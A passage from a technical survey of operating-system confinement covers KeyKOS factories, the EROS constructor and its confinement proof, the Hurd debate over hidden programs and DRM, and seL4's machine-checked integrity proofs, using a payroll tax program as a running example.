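Permitted holes can help with billing, a problem Hydra left unsolved. Suppose the tax firm wants payment for each run, and the computer service operates a billing program that both sides trust. The firm installs a key to the billing program as a hole, and the company installs an identical key in its reference factory. The comparison then returns 0, and Tax can send a bill. However, the factory only establishes which program the hole leads to. If Tax may choose the amount, it can still encode part of a salary in it, as in Lampson's example. The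 billing program would have to prevent this itself, for instance by charging a fixed price.

The factory also protects the tax firm. The company's key lets it call Tax but not read Tax's code or memory. This deals with much of the reverse problem that Lampson set aside. The company could still learn something about the program by sending it invented salaries and studying the results, as it could with any service that returns results.

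The customer controls the storage, but the Google Patents text requires the customer to supply an official space bank, and a factory can check that the bank is official. Otherwise, a dishonest company could supply a false bank that kept its own keys to the pages it sold, and could then read Tax's working data from those pages.

To repair a faulty instance, the tax firm needs to see inside it. The firm can obtain a key to the trusted program that builds its factory's instances, but it also needs a key to the particular instance from the customer. Either side can therefore prevent the inspection by withholding its key. With both keys, the firm can examine the instance, including any salaries still stored there, so it is safer for the customer to reproduce the fault with invented data first.

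### Whether freely copied capabilities can be confined

KeyKOS lets programs copy keys (its capabilities) and pass them on without restriction. Critics of capability systems had long argued that this makes confinement impossible. The argument mattered to the American military, whose policy does not let users decide who may see classified data.

Miller and colleagues call this conclusion the "Confinement Myth" and trace it through several papers. Karger wrote in 1988 that capability systems had "a fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem". Wallach, Balfanz, Dean and Felten later argued, in a paper on Java security, that two programs that can exchange references can share their capabilities without the system's involvement, so anyone who gives a program a capability must trust that program to take care of it.

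The reply rests on the connectivity rule. Tax can copy its keys without limit, but it can deliver one to Collector only if something already connects them. Wallach and colleagues were right about programs that can communicate, but they overlooked the possibility that the system might keep two programs from communicating. Karger himself acknowledged in the same work that KeyKOS achieved confinement through its factories.

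Miller and colleagues think the comparison with door keys misled people, because the owner of a door key can give a copy to anyone. The comparison does fit systems in which a capability is a secret string of bits, because a program can send it wherever it can send data. Boebert's 1984 argument that an unmodified capability system cannot enforce the \*-property also assumes that capabilities can be sent as data. This assumption does not hold in KeyKOS, where the kernel keeps keys and data apart.

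*Capabilities support custom security policies*, a note by a member of the KeyKOS development group, offers another explanation. Some formal models covered only the kernel, which led to the conclusion that capabilities cannot confine. The KeyKOS kernel has no rule about confinement, which the factory provides instead. The factory runs outside the kernel as ordinary code with its own keys, so a model of the kernel alone leaves it out.

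Other designers had proposed limiting copying directly, with capabilities that programs could not copy, that expired, or that worked only under certain conditions. Rajunas and colleagues found none of these convenient, or even convincingly adequate. They also rejected attaching a security label to every capability, because they thought security depended on who was connected to whom.

Connectivity answers the claim that free copying rules out confinement, but it does not by itself give the military what it wanted, because a KeyKOS customer can skip the check or accept a dangerous hole. To remove that choice, whoever sets up the system must separate the groups of users in advance, with no keys connecting them. Rajunas and colleagues also planned a security administrator that would record every connection and its history, but in 1986 they had only a prototype of its database.

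### The record in use

Construction of KeyKOS began in 1975 under the name Gnosis, according to Agorics' *KeyKOS Documentation*. A separate company, Key Logic, took over development after 1985, and Agorics later licensed the system. Sources disagree about when commercial use started. Hardy dates the first production applications to January 1983, on an IBM 4341, while Agorics gives 1981 and describes a server that processed credit card transactions while running other applications. Hardy's date is more specific, and the 1986 paper also gives 1983.

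By 1986, programmers on this system created objects almost entirely through factories, and by the 1990 edition of Hardy's paper the compiler itself produced a factory from a source program. Programmers could also divide software into separate instances without much overhead. A call from one instance to another took about 200 machine instructions, which Rajunas and colleagues considered few for a complete change of code, memory and access rights. Hydra's programmers, by contrast, had avoided such calls because of their overhead.

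This is good evidence that people can build a system around factories and run a business on it, but much weaker evidence that the system kept secrets. Neither Hardy nor Rajunas and colleagues report how often a customer checked a stranger's factory, whether anyone tried to smuggle data out, or what an outside attacker could do. Years of use without a reported leak could mean that no leaks occurred or that nobody noticed them. The accounts also come mainly from people who built the system or companies that sold it.

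The customer has to rely on a large amount of code. Rajunas and colleagues count 25,000 lines of assembler in the kernel and another 25,000 lines outside it, including the official space bank, the factory creator and the program that checks users' identities. An error in any of this code could break confinement without creating a hole. For example, if the space bank mistakenly allocated the same page to both Tax and Collector, the two could communicate through it even though Payroll's check had returned 0.

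The patent gives a shorter list of programs that users must trust. Apart from the kernel, it includes only the factory creator, the program that creates builders of instances, and the program that creates lists of holes. It omits the space bank, although the shared-page example suggests that the bank belongs there. The Google Patents text also records the inventor's belief that the basic architecture could be proved secure mathematically, but it contains no proof.

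### Channels through the clock

Rajunas and colleagues claimed that KeyKOS has no conventional storage channels, such as shared files and shared variables, because programs share nothing unless someone has arranged it. Lampson's interlock leak, for instance, does not work in KeyKOS because a program that reads a page through a sense key sets no lock.

They admitted, however, that programs could communicate using the system clock. Suppose that Tax and Collector can both read the withholding tables. To send a 1, Tax reads a page of the tables that no program has used recently, so the kernel loads it from disk. To send a 0, Tax leaves the page alone. Collector then times its own read of the page. If the read is fast, the page was already in memory, and Collector records a 1. Tax needs only a sense key to do this, so the factory has no hole to report and Payroll's check returns 0.

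A program that both sides can call can carry a signal in the same way. In KeyKOS, a caller that finds such a program busy has to wait, so Tax could keep it busy or leave it free while Collector measures the delay. The patent's design seems to provide a candidate, because each instance holds a key to the trusted program that built it and the factory's owner can obtain a key to the same program.

Rajunas and colleagues expected the activity of other programs to mask these signals, though Lampson had already noted that coding can overcome such noise. They also listed some obscure cases, including an undocumented instruction, in which the hardware behaved unpredictably and a program could sense the difference.

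According to the 1986 paper, virtualizing the clock, much as Lipner had proposed in 1975, would close all the clock-based channels. IBM had made the necessary hardware change experimentally but did not sell it. The wristwatch objection to Lipner's scheme applies here too. The paper gives no measured rate for any of these channels.

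## Proof on paper: the EROS constructor and its confinement theorem

EROS, a redesign of KeyKOS, has a mathematical proof of its security, which KeyKOS never had. Its development began at the University of Pennsylvania in 1991 and later moved to Johns Hopkins University. Jonathan Shapiro, who led the development, and Samuel Weber published the proof in 2000 as *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism*. They proved that if a new program passes a short check before it starts, it can never change anything beyond what its customer has authorized. EROS was a research system and never went into commercial service, so the case for its confinement rests on this theorem rather than on a record of use.

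### Building a constructor

The constructor is the EROS counterpart of the factory. In October 2005 Shapiro, in *The EROS Constructor*, explained it on the l4-hurd mailing list, where developers of the Hurd, the GNU Project's operating system, were discussing a new design. A tax firm that wanted to offer its program to customers would proceed as follows:

1. The firm's linker, the tool that assembles a finished program, builds the program in memory.
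2. The linker asks the metaconstructor for a new constructor and supplies the storage and processor time it needs. The metaconstructor is a trusted system program that anyone may call, and it returns an empty constructor.
3. The linker installs capabilities one at a time, and specifies where each new instance of the program should hold each one. The program's own memory goes in this way too.
4. The linker seals the constructor, which from then on accepts no more capabilities and will create instances on request.
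5. The firm puts the sealed constructor in a directory where customers can find it.

Ordering an instance works much as it does in KeyKOS. Payroll supplies a space bank and a schedule capability, the EROS counterpart of a meter, and receives a capability to the new instance of Tax. Shapiro wrote that this was significantly faster than the usual way of starting a program on Unix, though he gave no figures.

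### What the customer asks

Before requesting a new instance, Payroll can query the constructor to check whether that instance would hold any capability to the outside world other than the ones Payroll provides. If it would not, Payroll can safely give it the salaries; otherwise, the company should probably keep them away from this program. This query replaces the KeyKOS procedure, in which a customer had to build a reference factory and compare it with the factory being checked.

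As with the factory's holes, only a capability that could be used to send data out makes the answer yes. Tax may still hold a capability that only lets it read the firm's withholding tables.

The constructor answers in constant time, regardless of how many capabilities the firm installed or how large the tables are. In *confinement with endogenous verification ??* (Brunswick, 2005), Brian Brunswick, a reader of the list, supposed that the system used a slower method, following chains of capabilities to find out what a program could reach. He also doubted that sorting capabilities into secure and insecure ones brought any benefit. Shapiro replied that this was close but not quite right, because the system computes whether a *newly created* subsystem will be confined.

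That restriction removes most of the work, because a new instance holds only what the constructor installs and what the customer supplies, while a program that has been running for a year may have picked up capabilities from anywhere. The constructor receives every installed capability individually, so it can classify each one on arrival and update a stored yes-or-no answer. Sealing makes that answer final, so the constructor only has to look it up when Payroll queries it.

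Brunswick then asked whether something behind a supposedly read-only capability might save data that a program sent to it. Shapiro answered that every capability the system counts as transitively read-only refers to a kind of object that the kernel implements, so the kernel enforces the restriction. An endpoint capability, which lets its holder send messages to another program, never qualifies. If the tax firm serves its tables through a database program, the constructor will therefore report an outside connection, even if that program is honest. To pass the check, the firm has to store the tables in pages and nodes that Tax reads directly.

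### Whether the constructor is genuine

A dishonest firm could imitate a constructor, just as it could imitate a factory. EROS guards against this by giving every constructor an operation that identifies the processes it has created. The metaconstructor is a constructor that creates all the others, so Payroll can use it to check whether the tax firm's constructor is official. If it is, Payroll can rely on the constructor's answer about Tax.

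Payroll must also have the real metaconstructor. Payroll has a capability for the metaconstructor because the software that creates user accounts gives one to every account, and EROS does not let the administrator change this. Shapiro regarded this as the end of the chain of trust, since anyone who distrusts the account software should not be running EROS.

An attacker can defeat this check by replacing both the constructor and the metaconstructor. A fake constructor alone would fail, because the real metaconstructor would not recognize it as official. But suppose the firm gets some program in the company's hierarchy of processes, such as the shell that starts the others, to pass on a fake metaconstructor. Payroll then uses the fake metaconstructor to check the fake constructor, receives confirmation that it is official, and sends the salaries. Shapiro thought this double substitution would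 be hard to achieve unless the shell was badly written. For inexperienced users, he suggested that an administrator might let only the software installer create constructors.

### The model and the theorem

The constructor checks Tax only once, before Tax runs. Shapiro and Weber had to show that this check determines what Tax can do from then on, whatever its code.

Their model describes a machine as a series of states. A state records which objects exist, including processes and the storage they use, and which capabilities each holds. Each operation takes the machine from one state to the next. A process can read or write data, fetch or store a capability, send a message, or create a new object, but only if it holds a capability that permits the operation. The model leaves out the processes' code and allows any sequence of permitted operations, so the theorem covers every program the tax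 firm could write. It also applies to a broad class of capability systems, including EROS.

The theorem includes the check as an assumption that, in the first state, every capability the new subsystem holds is either transitively read-only or authorized by the customer. Capabilities Payroll supplies count as authorized, and so does any outside connection Payroll has agreed to accept.

Lampson defined confinement by what a program can transmit. Shapiro and Weber worked instead with what it can mutate, meaning whose state it can change. The two are closely linked, because a program that wants to send data openly has to alter something that another program can read. In slightly simplified form, the argument uses two sets. *E* stands for the confined subsystem, *S* for the first state and *A* for whatever the customer authorized:

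- mutated(*E*, *r*) is everything that *E* has actually affected during a run *r*. Indirect effects count. If Tax writes to a page, and Payroll reads the page and then updates a file, the set contains the page, Payroll and the file.
- mutable(*E*, *S*) is everything that *E* could ever affect. It depends only on the capabilities in state *S*, and it assumes that every program passes on whatever it can.

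An object created during the run counts with the object that created it. The theorem then combines two inclusions:

mutated(*E*, *r*) ⊆ mutable(*E*, *S*), for every run *r* that starts from *S*

mutable(*E*, *S*) ⊆ *E* ∪ mutable(*A*, *S*), if *E* passes the check

The first result means that a bound calculated from the starting state holds for all of the infinitely many possible runs. The second means that the bound for a subsystem that passes the check contains only the subsystem itself and what it could affect through authorized capabilities. The bound therefore includes Collector only if Payroll has authorized a path to it.

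The bound depends on what counts as "authorized." If Payroll allows Tax to call a billing program, the bound expands to cover everything the billing program could affect, including the tax firm's records. It cannot take into account that the billing program charges a fixed price, because the model does not represent what programs actually do. The theorem therefore gives no protection against Lampson's leak through the bill.

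A customer can at least end an authorized connection. Miller and colleagues describe how to do so with a forwarder, a small object that passes messages on until its creator tells it to stop. Payroll would give Tax a capability for the forwarder instead of one for the billing program. Tax would keep that capability after the run but could no longer use it to reach the billing program. Heiser (2002), in lecture notes on EROS, describes a larger version, in which a reference monitor oversees transfers of capabilities, inserts forwarding objects, and cuts them off when the security policy changes. He noted that there was no data on the overhead of this indirection. Cutting off a forwarder does not recover data that has already passed through it.

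### The induction in plain steps

Shapiro and Weber used induction to prove something about every possible run. They showed that a condition holds in the first state and that no single operation can make it false, so it holds in every later state. Simplified, the condition has two parts. First, every capability inside the subsystem refers to something else inside it, is weak (the EROS term for transitively read-only), or derives from an authorized capability. Second, no outside program has a capability into the subsystem except through an authorized connection.

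The check guarantees the first part at the start. The second part holds because the instance is new, and only the customer who ordered it receives a capability to it. The remaining work is to go through the operations:

- *Writing data.* No capability moves, so the condition stays true. Tax cannot write through a weak capability, so whatever it changes is inside the subsystem or authorized.
- *Fetching a capability.* If Tax fetches through a weak capability, what it receives is weak too. If it fetches from an object inside the subsystem, the condition already covered the capability that was stored there. If it fetches through an authorized capability, the result counts as derived from an authorized one.
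- *Sending or storing a capability.* Tax needs a capability to the recipient that allows this, and the only such recipients are inside or authorized.
- *Creating an object.* At first only its creator has a capability to it, so the new object simply enlarges the subsystem.
- *Operations by outsiders.* Collector may do anything its own capabilities allow, but the connectivity rule keeps it from acquiring one to Tax.

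Collector can also change the withholding tables while Tax is running, and Tax can read the changes. The theorem allows this because confinement restricts only what comes out of the confined program, so the tax firm can send in as many instructions as it likes.

### Why an ordinary read-only capability is not enough

The induction depends heavily on the step in which Tax fetches a capability. Suppose the firm's tables consist of a node, N, whose first slot contains a capability to read and write a page, P, which Collector can read. The table below compares what happens when Tax starts with an ordinary read-only capability for N and when it starts with a weak one.

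| Operation | Read-only capability for N | Weak capability for N |
|---|---|---|
| Tax fetches the capability for P | Tax can read and write P | Tax can only read P |
| Tax writes the salaries to P | The write succeeds | The kernel refuses |
| Collector reads P | Collector has the salaries | Collector finds the old table |

The ordinary read-only capability stops Tax from changing N, as intended, but does not stop it from using what it finds there. After the first operation, Tax holds a capability that refers to an outside object, is not weak, and does not come from anything the customer authorized. The condition is now false, so the induction fails.

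The kernel must also weaken the capabilities fetched at every level, as Heiser's notes specify and a KeyKOS sense key ensures. If the kernel only made each fetched capability read-only, the firm could put another node, M, between N and P, and Tax could fetch an unweakened capability for P from M.

With a weak capability, the constructor does not need to check what the tables contain now or will contain later, so their size has no effect on the time it takes to answer Payroll. Searching the tables when the firm installs them, and rejecting any that contain a capability for writing, would not be enough, because the firm still owns the tables and could add such a capability afterward.

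### From the model to the machine

The theorem is true of the model, but a real kernel may differ from the model. Suppose the EROS kernel had a mistake that, in one rare case, returned a fetched capability without weakening it. Tax could then use that capability to write the salaries to the tables, even though the proof was correct. Slides for a talk at Cambridge (Shapiro, 2004) list the confinement mechanism as verified and the implementation as "not (and won't be)". Shapiro was by then pursuing verified code elsewhere, and the same year he, Northup and colleagues presented *Toward a Verified, Secure, General-Purpose Microkernel*. The proof in *seL4 enforces integrity*, which is about a different kernel, does extend to the C code.

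Confinement also depends on programs outside the kernel. In the model, a newly created object is always new, but on a real machine the space bank has to ensure this, as it does in KeyKOS. The theorem also assumes that the initial check has been done correctly, which depends on the constructor and metaconstructor code.

Brunswick had asked how reliable the check was and whether it proved what it was supposed to. Shapiro granted that there could be bugs, but argued that EROS was still much better off than systems built to POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, because POSIX has no comprehensive definition of correct behavior by which to judge a program wrong. This is a fair argument for having a specification. If a fetched capability came back at full strength, a programmer would know that the fault was in the kernel and not the design. But a specification does not show how many such faults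 remain, and EROS never had the years of commercial work that might have exposed them.

M. Scott Doerrie, who co-wrote the 2004 microkernel paper, later returned to the theorem in his Johns Hopkins thesis, *Confidence in Confinement*. Shapiro and Weber had written their proof for human readers, who can overlook a missing case. Doerrie's proof is mechanized, which means that a computer program checks every step. In the subtitle, he also calls it axiom-free. An axiom in such a proof is a statement that the program accepts without proof, and a false one can make the whole proof worthless. Mechanization makes an error in the reasoning far less likely, but it doesn't show that a particular kernel behaves as the model does.

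Even if the kernel matched the model perfectly, the theorem would still cover only overt channels. The model contains capabilities, objects and operations, but no clock, processor cache or disk arm, so mutation in the theorem means a change that a program makes through a capability. Tax could still signal to Collector through the time a shared page takes to load, as it could in KeyKOS. Tax needs only a weak capability to do this, so it would pass the check and could leak the salaries without contradicting the theorem.

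### The dispute over hidden programs

Like the factory, the constructor hides Tax's code and memory from Payroll, although that memory comes from the company's own storage. In the spring of 2006, developers on the l4-hurd list argued at length about this secrecy and whether the new Hurd should have constructors. Some thought a mechanism for hiding a program from its user was also a mechanism for digital rights management (DRM), the technology publishers use to control what buyers can do with films, music and software.

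The GNU Project's *How Much Confinement Do We Want?*, a wiki page collecting positions on that question, separates two properties that the constructor combines. Confinement means that a program cannot communicate outward through unauthorized channels. Encapsulation means that nobody can extract information from a program unless the program permits it. The page also calls confinement "trivial" when the same party creates and starts the program, and "non-trivial" when one party creates it and another starts it. The constructor provides the non-trivial kind.

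Under trivial confinement, Payroll would load the tax program itself and choose every capability the program received. If Payroll provided only the salary file and a place to put the results, Tax could not send the salaries to Collector. But the company would have a complete copy of the program and the tables, which it could inspect, alter or give to someone else.

Marcus Brinkmann, a Hurd developer, considered the constructor's version of confinement unethical. In a message of 30 April 2006 headed *Re: How to add confinement to the Hurd?*, he argued that it splits ownership of digital content between one party who can read and modify the content and another who can only decide how long it exists. The company would be the second party, because it could destroy its instance of Tax at any time but never look inside. This conflicts with what the GNU Project's page calls the principle of user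 freedom, the right to use, inspect, alter and copy all the resources that belong to the user.

Bas Wijnen, another contributor to the Hurd, described the difference in terms of who has control. Under trivial confinement, a user can start a program from a debugger and set breakpoints in it before it runs. With a constructor, only the programmer can do so, although the user is usually the one who wants to. Wijnen concluded that the design deliberately gives the programmer control over the user, but said this was his personal opinion, not a consensus of the list.

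In the same thread, Pierre Thierry (2006) asked how the critics would handle a case similar to the tax program. Alice has written a program whose algorithm she cannot disclose, and Bob must run it on a file he has to keep secret. Trivial confinement protects Bob's file but exposes Alice's algorithm. Shapiro agreed that Bob could not inspect the memory of a program that used Bob's storage, but said he failed to see "any intrinsic problem in this". He suspected that this was the heart of the disagreement. Brinkmann accepted that it was at the heart of that particular issue, but called the issue a side note. Shapiro also rejected Brinkmann's description of the constructor. He wrote that anyone who creates an instance may carry out any operation that the program supports. That is true, but the programmer decides which operations the program supports.

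A separate exchange in June concerned whether a system could keep constructors and still prevent DRM. According to a reply from Shapiro, his Johns Hopkins colleague Eric Northup worried that the Hurd would give up the security benefits of the KeyKOS design. In *Re: Confinement (even with TPMs) and DRM are not mutually exclusive*, Northup proposed that the system offer no way to authenticate the low-level services that DRM depends on. A film player, for example, could not then detect whether the display driver was secretly recording the film, so a publisher would have little reason to rely on the player.

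Shapiro replied that no one could draw such a line. A DRM program that checks its device driver and a constructor that checks its space bank use the same mechanism, and programs in general have to authenticate the services they depend on. The tax firm needs the check on the space bank to keep Tax's memory private, as in KeyKOS. Payroll also relies on authentication when it uses the metaconstructor to check whether a constructor is genuine.

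This is a strong objection to Northup's compromise, but making it means accepting that a system with constructors provides the tools for DRM, which is much of what the critics had claimed. The critics object to encapsulation, though, and a company that only wants to stop its salary data from leaking does not need encapsulation if it can get the program's code. If the tax firm refuses to release the code and has no way to hide the program on the company's machine, it will probably offer the program only as a service on its own computers, and the company would have to send the salary data there.

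## Machine-checked proof of bounds on authority: seL4

The EROS proof covered only a model of the kernel. seL4, a capability kernel developed at NICTA and the University of New South Wales in Sydney, has proofs that extend to its C code. Two of them establish limits on authority. One shows that programs can never acquire capabilities beyond those allowed by a policy fixed in advance, and the other shows that they can never modify anything without the policy's permission.

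seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it provides only a few basic services, such as memory, processes and messages, and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. This keeps it small enough to verify. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, counted 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler, while the KeyKOS kernel had 25,000 lines of assembler. As in KeyKOS, the kernel stores capabilities in its own tables, and a program refers to one by its position.

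### Checked proofs and refinement

The seL4 proofs are checked by machine, as Doerrie's were for EROS. The seL4 researchers use the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Elkaduwe (2010), in *A Principled Approach To Kernel Memory Management*, gives an example of what machine checking adds. People reading a diagram on paper take for granted that a "new" object does not overlap an old one. That assumption is not built into Isabelle, so he had to define what counts as new and prove that every operation respects the definition.

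To prove that the C code refines the model, the researchers show that if the two start in matching states, then whatever the C code does in one kernel call, the model can take one or more steps to a state that again matches. Every state the C code can reach therefore matches a state the model can reach, so a property that holds in all the model's reachable states carries over to the code.

### Take-grant rules and the kernel's own memory

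*Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, by Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone, described the first protection model for the kernel. It was based on the take-grant model of the 1970s, which is used to calculate how capabilities can spread. The take-grant model represents the system as a graph, much like the earlier arrow diagrams, with rights marked on the arrows. A program with the take right over another can copy capabilities from it, and a program with the grant right over another can copy its own capabilities to it. seL4 has no take right, so the rights in its model are Read, Write, Grant and Create.

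The main addition to the classical model is the Create right. The classical model lets any program create objects, but on a real machine each object uses memory, including memory for the kernel's own records. When seL4 starts, it sets aside a fixed amount of memory for itself and gives the first program, the resource manager, capabilities for all the rest, known as untyped memory. After that, the kernel never allocates memory on its own initiative, so a program must supply untyped memory to create a new process or table of capabilities.

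This should also prevent a memory version of the disk-quota channel that Schiller described to Millen. If Tax and Collector have separate untyped memory, Tax cannot use up memory that Collector might otherwise have received.

The kernel also will not turn a region of memory into new objects while capabilities for earlier objects there still exist. The space bank enforced this rule in KeyKOS and EROS, but in seL4 the kernel enforces it, so a proof about the kernel can cover it.

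### Subsystems with no grant connection

The model treats processes and other objects alike, as entities. Two entities are connected, written *x* ↔ *y*, if either holds a capability with the Grant right over the other. A chain of such connections is written *x* ↔\* *y*, and a subsystem consists of everything that such chains join. Elkaduwe and colleagues proved two theorems about any sequence of operations, including ones that create new entities:

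- If *x* ↔\* *y* is false now, *x* will never be able to give *y* a capability, or *y* give one to *x*.
- The capabilities of a subsystem, taken together, will never give it more authority over an existing entity than they do now.

An example with four processes shows how a single capability can undo this separation. Payroll has used its grant capability for Tax to give Tax a capability for the salary file. Collector has a grant capability for Updater, the tax firm's program for maintaining its withholding tables. Each process also has a grant capability for itself, as the researchers' own resource manager arranges. Payroll and Tax are in one subsystem and Collector and Updater are in the other, so by the second theorem, Collector can never get a capability for the salary file.

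Now someone gives Updater a grant capability for Tax, so that it can deliver new tables when the law changes. This puts all four processes in one subsystem, and the tax firm's programs can proceed as follows:

1. Updater gives Tax a grant capability for Updater.
2. Tax gives Updater the capability for the salary file.
3. Collector gives Updater a grant capability for Collector.
4. Updater gives Collector the capability for the salary file.

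The new capability was for deliveries into Tax, but step 1 used it to open a path out. This is why the definition of a subsystem ignores the direction of connections. The test can be too strict in a small, fixed system where no process has a grant capability for itself, because step 1 might then be impossible.

The seL4 proof work includes an example system with a resource manager, two processes and two blocks of untyped memory. While the manager holds grant capabilities for both processes, everything is in one subsystem. The manager gives each process a block of memory, then removes its own capabilities and exits, which separates the two processes. A proof checked in Isabelle shows that the first process can then never gain authority over the second one's memory.

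But each process in this example still has a write capability for the other, because the researchers wanted the two to communicate. If the processes were Tax and Collector, Tax could write the salaries to Collector without contradicting either theorem. The theorems limit which capabilities a subsystem can acquire, but not what data it sends through the capabilities it has. To confine Tax in Lampson's sense, the company would have to withhold the write capability as well. Elkaduwe later also used the model to study indirect access to data, including complete isolation in both directions.

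### A policy fixed in advance

Elkaduwe and colleagues only sketched how to connect their model to the kernel. Later attempts to prove that the kernel refines a take-grant model proved difficult because one kernel call can correspond to several take-grant steps, and the conditions for a later step may no longer hold partway through the call. In *seL4 enforces integrity* (2011), Sewell and colleagues compared the kernel with a fixed policy instead.

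The policy is a graph. Whoever designs the system gives a label to every process and object, and many objects can share one. This matters because a running system can contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities. The arrows between labels show what each component may do to the others. For the tax program, a policy might contain these:

- Payroll may send to a message point called Request, and Tax may receive from it.
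- Tax may send to a message point called Reply, and Payroll may receive from it.
- Tax may read the withholding tables, and Collector may read and write them.

The policy is an upper bound, so a component may have less authority than its arrows allow. In simplified form, let *P* be the policy and auth(*s*) all the authority that exists in state *s*, expressed in the same labels. If a component makes a kernel call that takes the machine from state *s* to state *s′*, the two theorems are:

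*Authority confinement:* if auth(*s*) ⊆ *P*, then auth(*s′*) ⊆ *P*

*Integrity:* if auth(*s*) ⊆ *P*, then everything that differs between *s* and *s′* is something *P* lets the component change

Both hold for each kernel call and therefore for any sequence of them. auth(*s*) includes more than capabilities. For example, once a process has started to send a message, the kernel does not check the process's capability again before completing the send, so the unfinished message also counts as authority.

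Under the example policy, Tax can change its own memory and the state of its exchanges with Payroll. It cannot write the salaries to the tables or send them to Collector, whatever its code does. The integrity theorem covers only writes, so the 2011 proof left open whether the kernel might let a program learn data that it had no authority to read. A separate information-flow proof addressed this later.

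The theorems apply only if the policy is well formed for the component that makes the call. One condition is that this component must not have complete control over any other. Another is that if one component has a grant arrow to a message point, which lets it send capabilities there, and another component can receive them, the policy must give each complete control over the other. Together these conditions force the two to share a label, so the theorems do not separate them.

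The restriction exists because a sender that puts a capability into another program's table can later take capabilities out of it. Sewell and colleagues saw no strong reason to forbid grants from a trusted component to an untrusted one, but found the exact condition hard to state and had not needed it. For the tax program, the restriction means Payroll must send the salaries as data. If Tax needs a capability for a file, another component has to install it.

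The main example is a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks without letting data pass between them. The router inside it runs Linux, which has far too much code to verify. When the user switches networks, a small trusted manager destroys the router and creates a new one with access only to the other network. The theorems limit what the router can do, but they do not apply to the manager, which has access to both networks. The manager's code therefore needs a separate proof.

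### From the specification to the C code

Sewell and colleagues proved both theorems about a detailed specification of the kernel. An earlier refinement proof, finished in 2009, showed that the C code implements this specification, so the theorems also apply to the code. According to *Which code is verified?*, a post on the project's forum, the proof assistant rejects the proof unless every function that a kernel call can reach has either a proof or an explicit assumption.

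The guarantee about programs' memory carries over to the C code unchanged, but the guarantee about the kernel's private data becomes somewhat less precise. The specification records which capability derives from which as a simple map, while the C code stores this in a linked list. When Tax deletes a capability, the C code may have to change a pointer in a neighboring record that belongs to Collector, even though Collector's entry in the map doesn't change. This is harmless for integrity, but the researchers warned that a proof of confidentiality would need more care, because the C code may contain sources of information that don't appear in the specification.

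The proof took four months and about ten person-months, and comes to 10,500 lines of Isabelle. It uncovered no violation of integrity and required no change to the kernel. An earlier proof had found a few access-control violations in the specification. These involved rights that made little sense, such as a read-only capability for a thread, and the developers removed them. The work on integrity did clarify a known problem with the kernel's fast method for calling another program and waiting for its reply. This method gave the caller so much authority that both programs had to share a label. In 2011, Payroll would therefore have had to use two separate message points, as in the example policy.

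### The customer's position in EROS and seL4

In EROS, Payroll checks each program when requesting a new instance of it. The seL4 theorems start from a policy that someone wrote when configuring the whole system. While running, the kernel checks only capabilities, not this policy, and the proof shows that the capabilities stay within the policy. A trusted manager can rearrange the system, but someone then has to write a new policy and show that the rearranged system fits it. This approach suits a device with a stable set of programs, but the constructor works much better for a company that obtains new programs from strangers every week.

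The evidence about the code itself is stronger for seL4 than for EROS. If seL4's verified C code had contained a kernel bug like the hypothetical one in EROS, which returned a fetched capability with its full authority, the proof would have failed.

The two systems also differ in what a customer must trust. An EROS customer decides which outside connections to accept, and otherwise relies on the system's own trusted programs. A seL4 customer relies on whoever wrote the policy, on the program that sets up the initial capabilities, and on any component with more authority than the theorems allow for. Developers can describe the initial capabilities in a language called capDL, and a verified program can then set them up as described. But if the description lets Tax write to the withholding tables, the program will give Tax that capability, and Tax can leak the salaries even though both theorems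 hold.

### The assumptions that remain

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what has to be true for the proofs to apply to a real machine:

- *Assembly code.* The roughly 340 lines of assembly in the Arm version, and a similar amount in the others, are correct.
- *Hardware.* The processor works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- *Caches and address translation.* The assembly code manages these correctly, and they do not otherwise affect how the kernel behaves.
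- *Boot code.* About 1,200 lines of code load the kernel correctly and bring it into a consistent initial state.
- *The kernel's own use of virtual memory.* The researchers have identified all the conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. Isabelle checks that the kernel meets the conditions on their list, but it cannot check that the list is complete.
- *Direct memory access.* No device reads or writes memory on its own, or any that does so behaves properly.
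- *Side channels.* The hardware model captures every relevant path for information. This applies only to the proof of confidentiality, and the foundation acknowledges that it is false, because timing channels are missing from the model.

Direct memory access is probably the most important of these for the salary file. Many disk controllers and network cards copy data to and from memory without involving the processor. If the tax firm supplied the driver for such a card, the driver could program the card to copy the salaries from Payroll's memory without making any request that the kernel could refuse. The seL4 Foundation therefore requires developers to verify drivers for these devices. Some machines have a unit called an IOMMU that limits which memory a device can reach, but according to the foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the proofs cover it.

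seL4's defect record suggests that the boundary between proof and assumption matters in practice. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional defects in verified code since 2009 and no integrity defects since the integrity proof. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code. This is the project's own account, but the code is public and outsiders can look for counterexamples. In 2026 the developers audited the code that the proofs do not cover and fixed several problems there and in unverified versions of the kernel. The AI company Anthropic had reported some of these problems. The Foundation's *seL4 News* describes some of the changes as relevant to security.

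### Which processors the proofs cover

Researchers have to adapt the proofs to each processor architecture. microkerneldude's *seL4 Integrity Enforcement Proved for RISC-V* (2021), a blog post, announced the integrity proof for RISC-V ten years after the original one. The newest addition came in 2026, when the company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, as *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announced. The current position is as follows:

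| Architecture | C code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |

Each entry applies to particular boards and settings. On ARMv7, for instance, the integrity proof does not cover the kernel's hypervisor mode, which runs whole operating systems as guests. A newer version of the kernel, for systems that combine critical and less critical real-time tasks, has only a proof that its C code matches the specification, and so far only on RISC-V.

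For some configurations, automated tools also verify that the compiler translated the C code correctly, so the compiler need not be trusted. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists this verification for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V, while the foundation's list of configurations mentions it only for ARMv7.

A company that ran its payroll on an ordinary x86 server therefore could not rely on the integrity theorem. If the server also used several cores, even the proof that the C code matches its specification would not apply, because the multicore version of seL4 is unverified.

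## Proof of bounds on information: noninterference

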